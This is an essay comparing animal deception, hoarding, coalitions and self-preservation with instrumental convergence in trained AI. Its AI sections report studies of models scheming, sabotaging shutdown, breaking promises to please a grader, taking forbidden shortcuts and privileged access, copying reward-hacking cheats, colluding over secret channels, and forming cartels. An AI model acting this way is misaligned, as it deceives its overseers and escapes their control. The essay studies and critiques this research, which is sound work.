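Suppose the food is in the bluest quadrant 50 percent of the time, in each of the next two 20 percent, and in the least blue 10 percent. Then H is about 1.22, so I is about 0.12.

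In the second experiment, the genes controlled the flashing. Information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell steeply until generation 46, because robots that lit up beside the food drew competitors to it. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

But the light never became completely uninformative. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots head for it, so a robot that lights up while feeding attracts others. Once most robots stop lighting up near food, the light is a poor guide, others respond to it less, and lighting up does little harm. Selection against lighting up then becomes so weak that new mutations keep restoring the behavior. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of the robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 percent did so more than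 half the time. In McNally and Jackson's model of deception, deceivers similarly gain less as they become more common.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Selection against lighting up was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. The team also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its earlier value from generation 250 on. Robots then lit up 8 percent of the time near food instead of 12 percent, as the explanation predicts. But the amount of information in the light did not fall, because the robots had become better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

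Like most cache protection, going dark is concealment rather than tactical deception. It also requires no understanding. These robots had no memory and could not learn during their lives, so they could hardly have represented what another robot knew. A conflict of interest and selection for feeding were enough to produce this behavior. The experiment does not show how common such conditions are, since the team designed the arena so that robots would compete and could see each other's light.

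Later work has looked more closely at when robots' interests conflict. The University of Lausanne's *The evolution of communication in robots* lists a 2011 study in which the same three researchers found that relatedness influences how reliable the robots' signals are. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a 2025 review, describes robots that reduce their own chances of survival to help those they share information with. Communication can also evolve to be useful. According to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, swarms in an earlier experiment with food and poison performed better when they could communicate by light.

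### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

The result can continue a text but is not yet a reliable assistant. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then often on preferences. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgment of which is better, and adjust the weights to make the better answer more likely.

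The last stage of training is usually reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks the answer or runs the code. Reinforcement learning is the stage most like the robots' evolution, because it favors whatever behavior scores well. But the robots started with random genes, whereas the model has already been trained on many human descriptions of lying, stealing and plotting.

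### The lesson of the signing apes

Much of the early evidence that language models deceive people or resist control came from striking examples. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They focus on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want.

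The ape research seemed promising at first. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee named Washoe 132 signs of American Sign Language, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson reported more than 1,000 signs for Koko, a gorilla. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He also filmed Nim's sessions with his trainers and counted what Nim signed. The videos showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask for an orange over and over, with no grammar. After Terrace published these results, funding for the field collapsed.

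Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In a famous case, OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle for it. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Irwin Bernstein had made much the same complaint about the records of primate deception.

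They also criticize experiments that lack proper controls. In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which shows only that models follow instructions. In others, a model had to finish a set of problems but also shut itself down, and it sometimes kept working. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. Without a theory of what scheming is, researchers cannot say which results would count as evidence for it. Words like "pretend" and "willing" make an ambiguous result sound like a discovery about the model's mind.

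The critique is convincing about many of the early demonstrations, and later work has supported part of it. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *Instrumental Choices* that some studies had reported high rates of models sabotaging their own shutdown, but that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this, according to a follow-up analysis. The comparison with apes has limits, though. Nim's results undermined the whole claim that he had learned language, because signing without grammar is not language. But an AI system that misleads its user harms the user whether or not it has anything like an intention. Summerfield and colleagues do not say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems, and they acknowledge that some of the studies they discuss used good methods.

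Researchers have answered the critique with better experiments. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that several leading models showed behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests that the company developed with the safety organization Apollo Research. Experiments from 2026 vary one condition at a time or commit to an analysis in advance, which makes them a better basis for asking whether training produces instrumental behavior.

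### Instrumental answers at 16 stages of training

If reinforcement learning pushes models toward instrumental goals, their answers should show more signs of those goals as training proceeds. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026). RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines the reward. They gave the same 76 test items to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers have released versions from many points in its training.

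The items cover six kinds of behavior, including evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. In one item, the model is the organizer of a climate conference. It is told that influential skeptics might disrupt the event and asked for its plan, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behavior, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the answers again.

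The table shows a selection of the results, in percent. The third column is simply the remainder of the second.

| Stage of training | GPT-4o: instrumental | GPT-4o: not instrumental | Judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| After examples | 25.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| After preferences | 38.2 | 61.8 | 64.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 55.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 450 | 35.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
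| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Final model | 11.8 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The rate rose from 25.0 percent to a peak of 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 percent. Most of the rise came earlier, during preference training. The rest was six items out of 76, which could easily be chance. The evidence for the final decline is stronger. Compared with the version trained only on examples, the final model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 items and started on 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time.

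Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems gives it little incentive to seek resources or deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning may also narrow a model's output to the kinds of reasoning that earn reward. Under either explanation, instrumental behavior would depend on what the training rewards rather than increasing automatically with capability.

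The judges are a serious weakness. They agreed on 69 percent of answers on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. But the last two columns of the table are almost identical, as they would be if Gemini had marked almost nothing as instrumental at any stage. The average difference between the judges' scores also suggests this, since it nearly equals GPT-4o's average score. The whole rise and fall therefore seems to depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and nobody has checked a sample of the answers by hand.

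The answers also only describe what a model might do, since the model had no chance to act. A model could stop mentioning a plan and still act on it, or describe one it would never carry out. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, more of their answers would have ended before reaching a plan, which could account for some of the decline.

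A version more than four times as large, with 32 billion parameters (weights), also gave fewer instrumental answers after reinforcement learning than before preference training (22.4 percent compared with 35.5 percent). The team did not test it at the stages in between. It belongs to the same family of models, so this result doesn't show that other developers' training would have the same effect.

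### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to pursue high scores. A grader scores every task, so working out what the grader rewards is useful for nearly all of them. Training supports this instrumental goal more directly than any other the model might acquire.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that aims for high scores and a model that does what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of programming and users who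 prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents said the grader rewarded, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from successive points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law. How much they sided with one of those three over another changed much less.

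The same team also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that would let it finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the models broke their promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
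|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87 percent | 9 percent |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences in a second test, which created an incentive to falsify a report.

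Making a promise with the intention of breaking it fits the definition of tactical deception, since a promise is a normal behavior that the supervisor is likely to misread. These results are stronger than most evidence from animals because the experimenters changed the model's beliefs and observed the effect. Bugnyar and colleagues could only use a peephole and a recording, without controlling what the ravens inferred from them.

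One problem with the method is that training a model on new documents may change it in unintended ways. Both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises, possibly because they made honesty more salient. The trend also comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

Some checks increase confidence in the measurement. Højmark and colleagues tried it on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of programming style, the first cheating model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the second pair, the cheating model shifted by only 15 points and the original by 2.

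The experiment does not show whether o3 pursues high scores as a final goal or an instrumental one, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both. A model might value approval for its own sake, as scrub-jays seem to value hiding food, or seek it to avoid changes to its other goals. Either motive would produce the same behavior as long as the grader kept watching.

The o3 results do not contradict the decline in OLMo-3, because the studies measured different things. A model could focus more on its grader and also write less about evading shutdown. The focus on the grader could even cause the decline, if the model predicted that a judge would disapprove of such writing, but nobody has tested whether this happened in OLMo-3.

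### Taking resources to finish a job

Better tests of resource acquisition let models act. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. In one task, the model faced a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without permission. In another, it could use an account with greater computing privileges than its own.

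The team ran each task under eight conditions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. These figures include two conditions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent. When the approved procedure could not succeed, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the basic condition. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

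The pattern suggests models mostly take the shortcut when they need it. This supports the idea that the behavior is instrumental, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the action alone is not enough to establish its cause. Some of the behavior may also come from habits instilled by a particular developer's training, since it varied so much between models.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found similarly little power-seeking when they put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system. They looked for five kinds, including acquiring more resources than a task required. Across 2,800 tasks, they estimated a combined rate for all five kinds of between zero and about 5 percent per model. The language models used as judges tended to flag too much, so the team used human ratings to correct the rates. The judges detected power-seeking every time the instructions explicitly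 called for it, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the low rates.

Neither experiment tests hoarding well. Taking another team's credits to finish a job is closer to pilfering than to caching, and an AI agent whose run ends after a few tasks has no later shortage to prepare for. Low rates in short tests are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it ran for months and competed for computing power.

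### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups, where they could support or corrupt one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted again in every round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

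Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 94 percent cheated once a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced the copying but did not stop it. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one still cheated.

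Some teams began cheating without an example. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that statement, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem, but 32 percent of agents that had never seen one also cheated on it.

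Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheating more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

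An accepted cheat could spread because its acceptance seems to give permission, or because it shows agents a method that works. The results support both explanations. The same cheat spread more when the record labeled it accepted, which supports the first. But agents also copied rejected cheats, whose main appeal was that they passed the test, which supports the second. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which cheating spread through a library of accepted work that 100 agents shared.

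The cheating spread among Vaid's agents by social learning, not through a coalition. The agents worked on separate copies of the problem, had no common opponent and gained nothing when a teammate cheated. They also didn't respond to recruitment. When the cheater recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Social learning can lead a group to behave badly without any of its members seeking an ally.

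### Collusion without clear alliances

*Colosseum* (2026) comes closer to testing for coalitions. It gives two agents in a cooperative group a secret channel, without telling them to collude, and compares them with agents that have no such channel. The pair's advantage over the rest of the group differed with and without the channel, as did the degree to which its messages looked like collusion, so the channel is a plausible cause. Because the experimenters chose the pair and supplied the channel, the test does not show whether agents would look for partners on their own.

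Reports from less controlled settings are more dramatic. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) reviews several cases, including one in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated an attack on another company's systems. The agents seem to have sought out others mainly after getting stuck, which would fit an instrumental reason for cooperating. But OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction had made them more willing to defer to a group. Like the primate records, a few incidents can show that a behavior occurs, but not how often it occurs or what would have happened under other conditions.

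Cartels are the closest parallel to animal coalitions in Anderson's review. In a simulated business competition, some Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. The behavior disappeared in a later model trained without either, so competition alone was not enough to produce cartels in that model. Conflicting goals can also produce hostility without partnership, as in another Anthropic experiment Anderson describes, where agents with incompatible instructions for the same software sabotaged one another.

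As of late 2026, sound tests of whether AI agents form alliances seem to be lacking. A good test would let agents meet repeatedly, choose their partners, and compete for something that a pair could win more easily than a single agent. It would also have to distinguish a preference for useful partners from a preference for copies of the same model, much as Gerber and colleagues asked whether male dolphins choose familiar companions or relatives.

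## What the animal cases share and where they differ

None of the three behaviors has firm support in all four groups. In the table below, "experiment" means that researchers changed an animal's situation and saw its behavior change, and "observation" means that they saw or filmed the behavior without such a test. "Disputed" means that the evidence is open to serious doubt or doesn't clearly fit the definition. "Not reported" means only that nobody seems to have described the behavior.

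| Group | Tactical deception | Caching | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvids | Disputed: moving food misleads thieves, but most cache protection is concealment | Experiment: jays and ravens hide food and adjust to watchers | Observation: ravens take sides in fights, and carrion crows attack jointly |
| Primates | Experiment: low-ranking capuchins give false alarms near food, perhaps without intent | Observation: captive squirrel monkeys hide food, but wild apes apparently do not | Observation: chimpanzees and macaques attack rivals together |
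| Cetaceans | Disputed: a few anecdotes about captive orcas | Not reported | Observation: male bottlenose dolphins herd females together |
| Cephalopods | Observation: male cuttlefish imitate females | Not reported | Not reported: octopuses hunt with fish but not against a common rival |

Coalitions appear in three of the four groups, and deception appears fairly clearly in two. Only corvids regularly cache food, and they may have inherited the habit from a single ancestor. Hoarding mostly evolved independently outside these groups, in animals such as rodents and bees.

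### Conditions that recur

Deception requires a rival that can be misled. In the clearest cases, the capuchins' false alarms and the male cuttlefish's female disguise, the rival would also lose a lot by ignoring the signal. The apparently honest threats between male giant cuttlefish fit this pattern, because an opponent can test them. Dolphins fit less well, because they have rivals to fool and allies to exploit, yet there are hardly any reports of deception. Dolphins may be hard to mislead, or observers in boats may be missing the deception.

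Storing food makes sense only if the food keeps. The soft fruit that apes eat doesn't keep. But some chimpanzees also crack nuts, which keep much longer, and nobody has seen them build up a supply. Great tits also eat seeds without storing them, in the same woods where other tits store thousands. An animal apparently also needs a lean season ahead and a reason to stay near its stores. The risk of theft explains why hoarders guard their food, but not why they hoard, since it makes a store less valuable.

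Lasting alliances form only among individuals that meet repeatedly and know one another. Cephalopods generally don't, and they have no known alliances. Bottlenose dolphins recognize one another by their whistles, yet researchers have not confirmed alliances in the Moray Firth or Doubtful Sound. Familiarity is apparently not enough, and there must also be something that two males can win or keep more easily than one.

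Each condition therefore looks more like a requirement than a cause. Even this conclusion is provisional, because the conditions come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. A fairer test would be to use the conditions to predict the behavior of animals that have played little part in the argument, such as parrots or elephants.

### Self-preservation and the octopus mother

Nearly all animals avoid danger and look for food, so self-preservation is the most widespread item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. This is weak evidence for his argument, though, which is about agents that try to survive as a means to other goals. Animals inherit hunger and fear from ancestors that lived long enough to breed, and they need not understand that staying alive helps them get anything else they want. Many species also share these tendencies because they have common ancestors, so the number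 of species that have them adds little evidence.

Selection favors survival only to the extent that it leads to more descendants. After mating, a female octopus guards her eggs, stops eating, repeatedly injures herself and dies. *Cephalopods as Predators* reports that brooding females of the common octopus eat about 90 percent less than usual. *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal* describes a female that brooded for 53 months, during which researchers saw no sign that she fed. Brooding usually takes up about a quarter of an octopus's life, so a female of this deep-sea species might live for nearly 18 years.

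The optic glands of a mother octopus, which do a similar job to the vertebrate pituitary gland, control her decline, so she does not die simply from exhaustion. When the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed these glands from brooding females of one species, the females abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived longer than normal.

*Steroid hormones of the octopus self-destruct system* (2022) reports that at least three chemical pathways in the glands of the California two-spot octopus become more active after reproduction. One makes pregnane steroids, which also support reproduction in other animals. The other two make a precursor of cholesterol and substances that other animals turn into bile acids, and nobody had linked either to death after breeding. The products of these pathways are good candidates for the signals that end the mother's life, but identifying them doesn't show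 which of them makes her stop eating.

Bostrom's argument is consistent with a mother octopus starving. Survival is worth pursuing as a means only while it serves the goal, and an octopus that breeds once may do best to put everything into her eggs. But she doesn't seem to be weighing her life against theirs, because she leaves her eggs once the glands are removed, even though the eggs are just as valuable to her reproduction as before.

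The operation is also relevant to another item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals unchanged. Hormones make the female stop hunting, guard her eggs and refuse food, and there is no sign that she resists the change. Smaller changes are routine, as when black-capped chickadees become keener to store food as the days shorten. Selection often favors such changes because an animal can need different things at different times of year or stages of life.

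There seems to be no report of an animal acting to keep its own final goals from changing. To do so, it would have to foresee that it will want something else and take steps to prevent this. Biologists still disagree about simpler foresight, such as whether New Caledonian crows that select a tool in advance are planning for future needs. The closest parallel may be self-control. In one experiment, cuttlefish waiting for a better meal turned away from food they could have eaten at once. At most, turning away helped them stick to their choice for a couple of minutes.

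Better technology has a clearer counterpart in animals, since some apes and crows make tools. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) also cites an experiment in which ravens saved tools for later use and tokens for later exchange, although other researchers interpret the result differently. Animals get better at many things by learning, but no animal is known to set out to improve its own mind.

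### Giving food, consoling victims and waiting

These groups also resemble one another in ways that have little to do with rivalry. In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) tested 72 birds from eight species in their social groups to find out which corvids give food to others. When a bird landed on a certain perch, its weight tipped a seesaw that made food available to the others. The bird got nothing itself and had to stay on the perch until another bird took the food. In control sessions, there was either no food or a net in front of the food.

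The two groups of azure-winged magpies delivered 98 and 64 percent of the food, and the carrion crows 57 percent. Ravens delivered 21 percent, rooks 2 percent and Siberian jays none. Females landed on the perch more often in species where birds other than the parents help raise the young, and males did so more often in species that nest in colonies.

The test came from research on primates. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, had used it with 24 groups from 15 species, including kindergarten children. The best predictor of giving was again help with the young, measured here as how much care they get from individuals other than the mother. Among the nonhuman species, brain size alone had a weak negative association with giving, which was no longer significant once the analysis included care.

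Similar tests in two distant lineages therefore suggest a similar cause. The corvid evidence is fragile, though. Only two of the eight species were cooperative breeders, and only 12 birds landed significantly more often when they could feed others than in either control. One group of just three New Caledonian crows delivered 70 percent of the food, while another of just two delivered none. Leaving out the jackdaws made the main result unstable.

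Consolation, or friendly contact from a bystander that calms the victim of a fight, is harder to test, because researchers would have to start the fights. Instead, they watch the victim for a few minutes after a fight and again at a similar time on another day. *Do Ravens Show Consolation?* (Fraser and Bugnyar, 2010) reports such observations for 152 fights among hand-raised ravens. On average, a bystander made friendly contact with the victim sooner in the observation after the fight than in the one on the other day in 38 percent of cases, and later in 15 percent. Such contact was more likely after intense fights, and the bystanders involved had closer ties to the victim than to the aggressor. In 6 of the 64 cases of consolation, another raven attacked the consoler within minutes, so the contact carried some risk.

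Fraser and Bugnyar did not measure whether the victims calmed down, but there is some evidence of this in bonobos. *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others* reports that victims consoled by a bystander scratched themselves, a sign of stress, about half as often as in control periods (0.19 compared with 0.37). The rate after fights with no friendly contact was 0.43, but the difference between consoled and unconsoled victims was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

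Captive dolphins also make friendly contact after fights. *Post-conflict affiliation as conflict management in captive bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* reports that contact from bystanders made renewed fighting between the opponents less likely. But *Functions of post-conflict bystander affiliations toward aggressors and victims in bottlenose dolphins* (Yamamoto, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2020) found that this contact did not reduce the opponents' attacks on other group members.

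The ability to wait for a better reward appears even in cephalopods. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* describes an experiment with six common cuttlefish. Each could eat a piece of king prawn at once or wait for a live grass shrimp, which it preferred. The delay began at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10. All six waited at least some of the time, and the most patient held out for 130 seconds. The cuttlefish that waited longest were also the quickest to learn which of two markers meant food, and to relearn when the experimenters switched them.

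*Waiting for a better possibility* cites a similar link in chimpanzees, where individuals with more self-control did better on a range of other tests. Corvids and parrots can also wait, and *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) compares their performance with that of primates. The reasons for the ability may differ between groups. The Cambridge researchers suspect that patience in cuttlefish is a by-product of lying camouflaged for long periods, an explanation that is unlikely to apply to chimpanzees.

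Waiting for something better, like gathering resources, helps with many different goals, so its repeated evolution fits instrumental convergence well. Giving food away for no return fits less easily. Selection may have favored it because animals that help each other raise more young, but the magpie that landed on the perch gained nothing by doing so. If magpies and marmosets want to feed their companions for its own sake, they have converged on a final goal rather than an instrumental one.

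### Biases in the record

Corvids, primates, cetaceans and cephalopods are in this comparison because people consider them clever, so finding deception or coalitions among them can't show that cleverness produced the behavior. That would require studying animals considered less clever just as closely, and such studies have often found unexpected abilities. Bräuer and colleagues cite cichlid fish that can work out that A ranks above C from knowing that A ranks above B and B above C, and coral reef fish that hunt together with other species. Mice also deceive their pursuers, and hyenas form coalitions against one another, which makes the four groups look less special.

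Unpublished failures distort the record in a different way. If 20 laboratories test for an ability that their animals lack, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, on average one laboratory will get a positive result. If only that laboratory publishes, the ability will seem real. Published failures help to correct this. For example, *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that adult bonobos did not take the chance to feed their companions in two kinds of test, whereas several earlier experiments had found bonobos generous.

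Field observers seldom report that they didn't see a behavior, so its absence is poorly documented. A diver who watches octopuses for a month and never sees one store food has little to write up. The "not reported" entries are therefore the least certain in the table.

One word can also cover several behaviors. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* points out that an animal may "share" food because it wants to or because a beggar keeps harassing it. In two experiments, bonobos opened a door to let another bonobo join them at a meal. Neither experiment tested whether they would open it without food in the room, so they may have wanted company more than they wanted to share.

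"Helping" can be just as misleading. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (2016), Tennie, Jensen and Call gave one group of chimpanzees a device that released a box of food to a partner. For another group, the same action prevented the partner from getting food. The chimpanzees used the device regardless of what it did to the partner, which would have looked like kindness if only the first group had been tested.

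A bystander's friendly contact with the victim of a fight can serve the bystander instead of consoling the victim. *Self-Protective Function of Post-Conflict Bystander Affiliation in Mandrills* describes how to tell consolation from self-protection. Consolation should come mainly from the victim's friends and relatives and reduce the victim's scratching. Self-protective contact should come mainly from animals that the victim often attacks after losing a fight, and make such attacks less likely. In mandrills, the evidence favored self-protection. *Monkey see, monkey feel?* adds that fights can upset bystanders too, so a bystander may approach the victim to calm itself.

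Another problem is the habit of ranking species by a single general intelligence. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Robert Barton and Louise Barrett argue that work celebrating convergence contradicts itself when it calls certain abilities "higher" or "advanced". Biologists do not call a metabolism advanced. Barton and Barrett point out that crows are described as feathered apes, but nobody asks whether people are wingless crows. They argue that the abilities researchers look for come from human psychology, and that brain size and neuron counts are too crude to measure how minds differ. The summary of *Evolutionary Origins of Complex Cognition* (2022) shows the same habit when it introduces complex abilities through primates and corvids, then credits cephalopods with "a subset" of them.

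Bräuer and colleagues likewise argue that there is no "one cognition". They say that skills such as tool use, perspective-taking and cooperation evolve separately, when a species' way of life requires them. Apes mostly fail to find hidden food by following a person's pointing finger, while some domesticated animals succeed. This doesn't show that apes are less intelligent, since wild apes rarely point things out to one another and have no reason to expect help from a competitor.

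The cuttlefish and chimpanzees are some evidence on the other side, because the individuals that waited longest also did well at other tasks. But a link between abilities within one species doesn't provide a scale for comparing species, and the cuttlefish result comes from only six animals. Bostrom's expectation that more intelligent agents will find useful means more often is therefore hard to test by comparing crows, apes and octopuses. Comparing close relatives that live differently, such as tits that hoard food and tits that don't, at least makes it easier to see what a particular ability is for.

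## How far the animal evidence carries over to trained AI

The animal cases bear on AI only if some of the pressures that shaped animals also act on machines. In 2023, researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, proposed using convergent evolution to look for such pressures. Alien scientists who knew nothing about water, but had models of sharks, dolphins and other animals and parts of their family tree, could probably learn something about how bodies move through fluids from the recurring torpedo shape. Similarly, nobody knows the general laws of intelligence, if there are any, but we can see where the same solution has evolved more than once.

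Biology differs from AI in many ways, but evolution has spent billions of years searching through body shapes, ways of controlling a body, and ways of processing information. If very different species arrived at the same solution, and human culture and technology did too, the pressure behind it may be general enough to act on AI. The 2023 proposal suggests agency and intelligence as candidates for such solutions and, more speculatively, sentience.

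However, an evolutionary pressure pulls a lineage toward a solution only if the lineage already meets certain starting conditions, and those conditions are often hard to identify. Sharks and dolphins converged on one shape partly because both have a backbone. Squid and lobsters, which have no backbone, live in the same water but look nothing like them. Some properties that alignment researchers assume to be convergent may therefore not extend to AI.

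In a companion argument, trees illustrate how to look for the starting conditions. Trees evolved many times, but only among vascular plants, whose water-conducting tissue apparently evolved just once, some 420 to 430 million years ago. Trees were likely once vascular plants existed, but might never have evolved without them. The starting conditions also depend on what counts as a tree. Tree ferns qualify if a tree is any tall, long-lived plant with a trunk, but only seed plants qualify if a tree must have growth rings. Similarly, cuttlefish are a good example of deception under a broad definition, but not under one that requires perspective-taking.

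This way of thinking could help prevent dangerous traits by blocking what they depend on. Someone who wanted a world without trees could cut down every tall plant, but would fail if they missed one. Preventing vascular plants from evolving would be more reliable. The argument's example for AI is situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself. This ability might develop only in systems that learn from the results of their own actions. That is a guess, and perhaps a poor one for language models, which can also learn about language models from their training text.

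The conditions that recur in the animal record, such as a rival that can be misled or food that can be stored, may be starting conditions for convergence. But every animal also has a body that needs food and a long line of ancestors that reproduced. Convergence might depend on these conditions too, and we could easily miss that because all the known cases meet them.

### Intelligence without a survival instinct

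*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argues that AI lacks one such condition, a history of natural selection. According to the essay, intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them. Animals want to survive because selection gave them that instinct, and intelligence helped individuals gain dominance among our violent primate ancestors. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

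Zador and LeCun point to intelligent animals that seldom seek dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not compete for rank. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

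Instrumental convergence does not require an urge to dominate, though the examples do show that an intelligent animal can lack one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off first, and it can prevent this without hindering its task, preventing it makes success more likely. The robot can act on this without fearing death, because it only has to recognize that it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

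In a public exchange with Russell, LeCun argued that a robot told to fetch coffee would have no reason to protect itself after delivering it, and that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they fight back. LeCun also argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. But orangutans may have little to gain from dominance, or may never have worked out that it would help them, so their behavior doesn't show that an agent would pursue power only weakly if it saw an advantage in it.

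Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) records a similar disagreement. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people don't behave this way, since someone asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't gather all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that self-preservation can't be a subgoal, because only a system that has to keep itself in existence, as a living body does, can care about anything.

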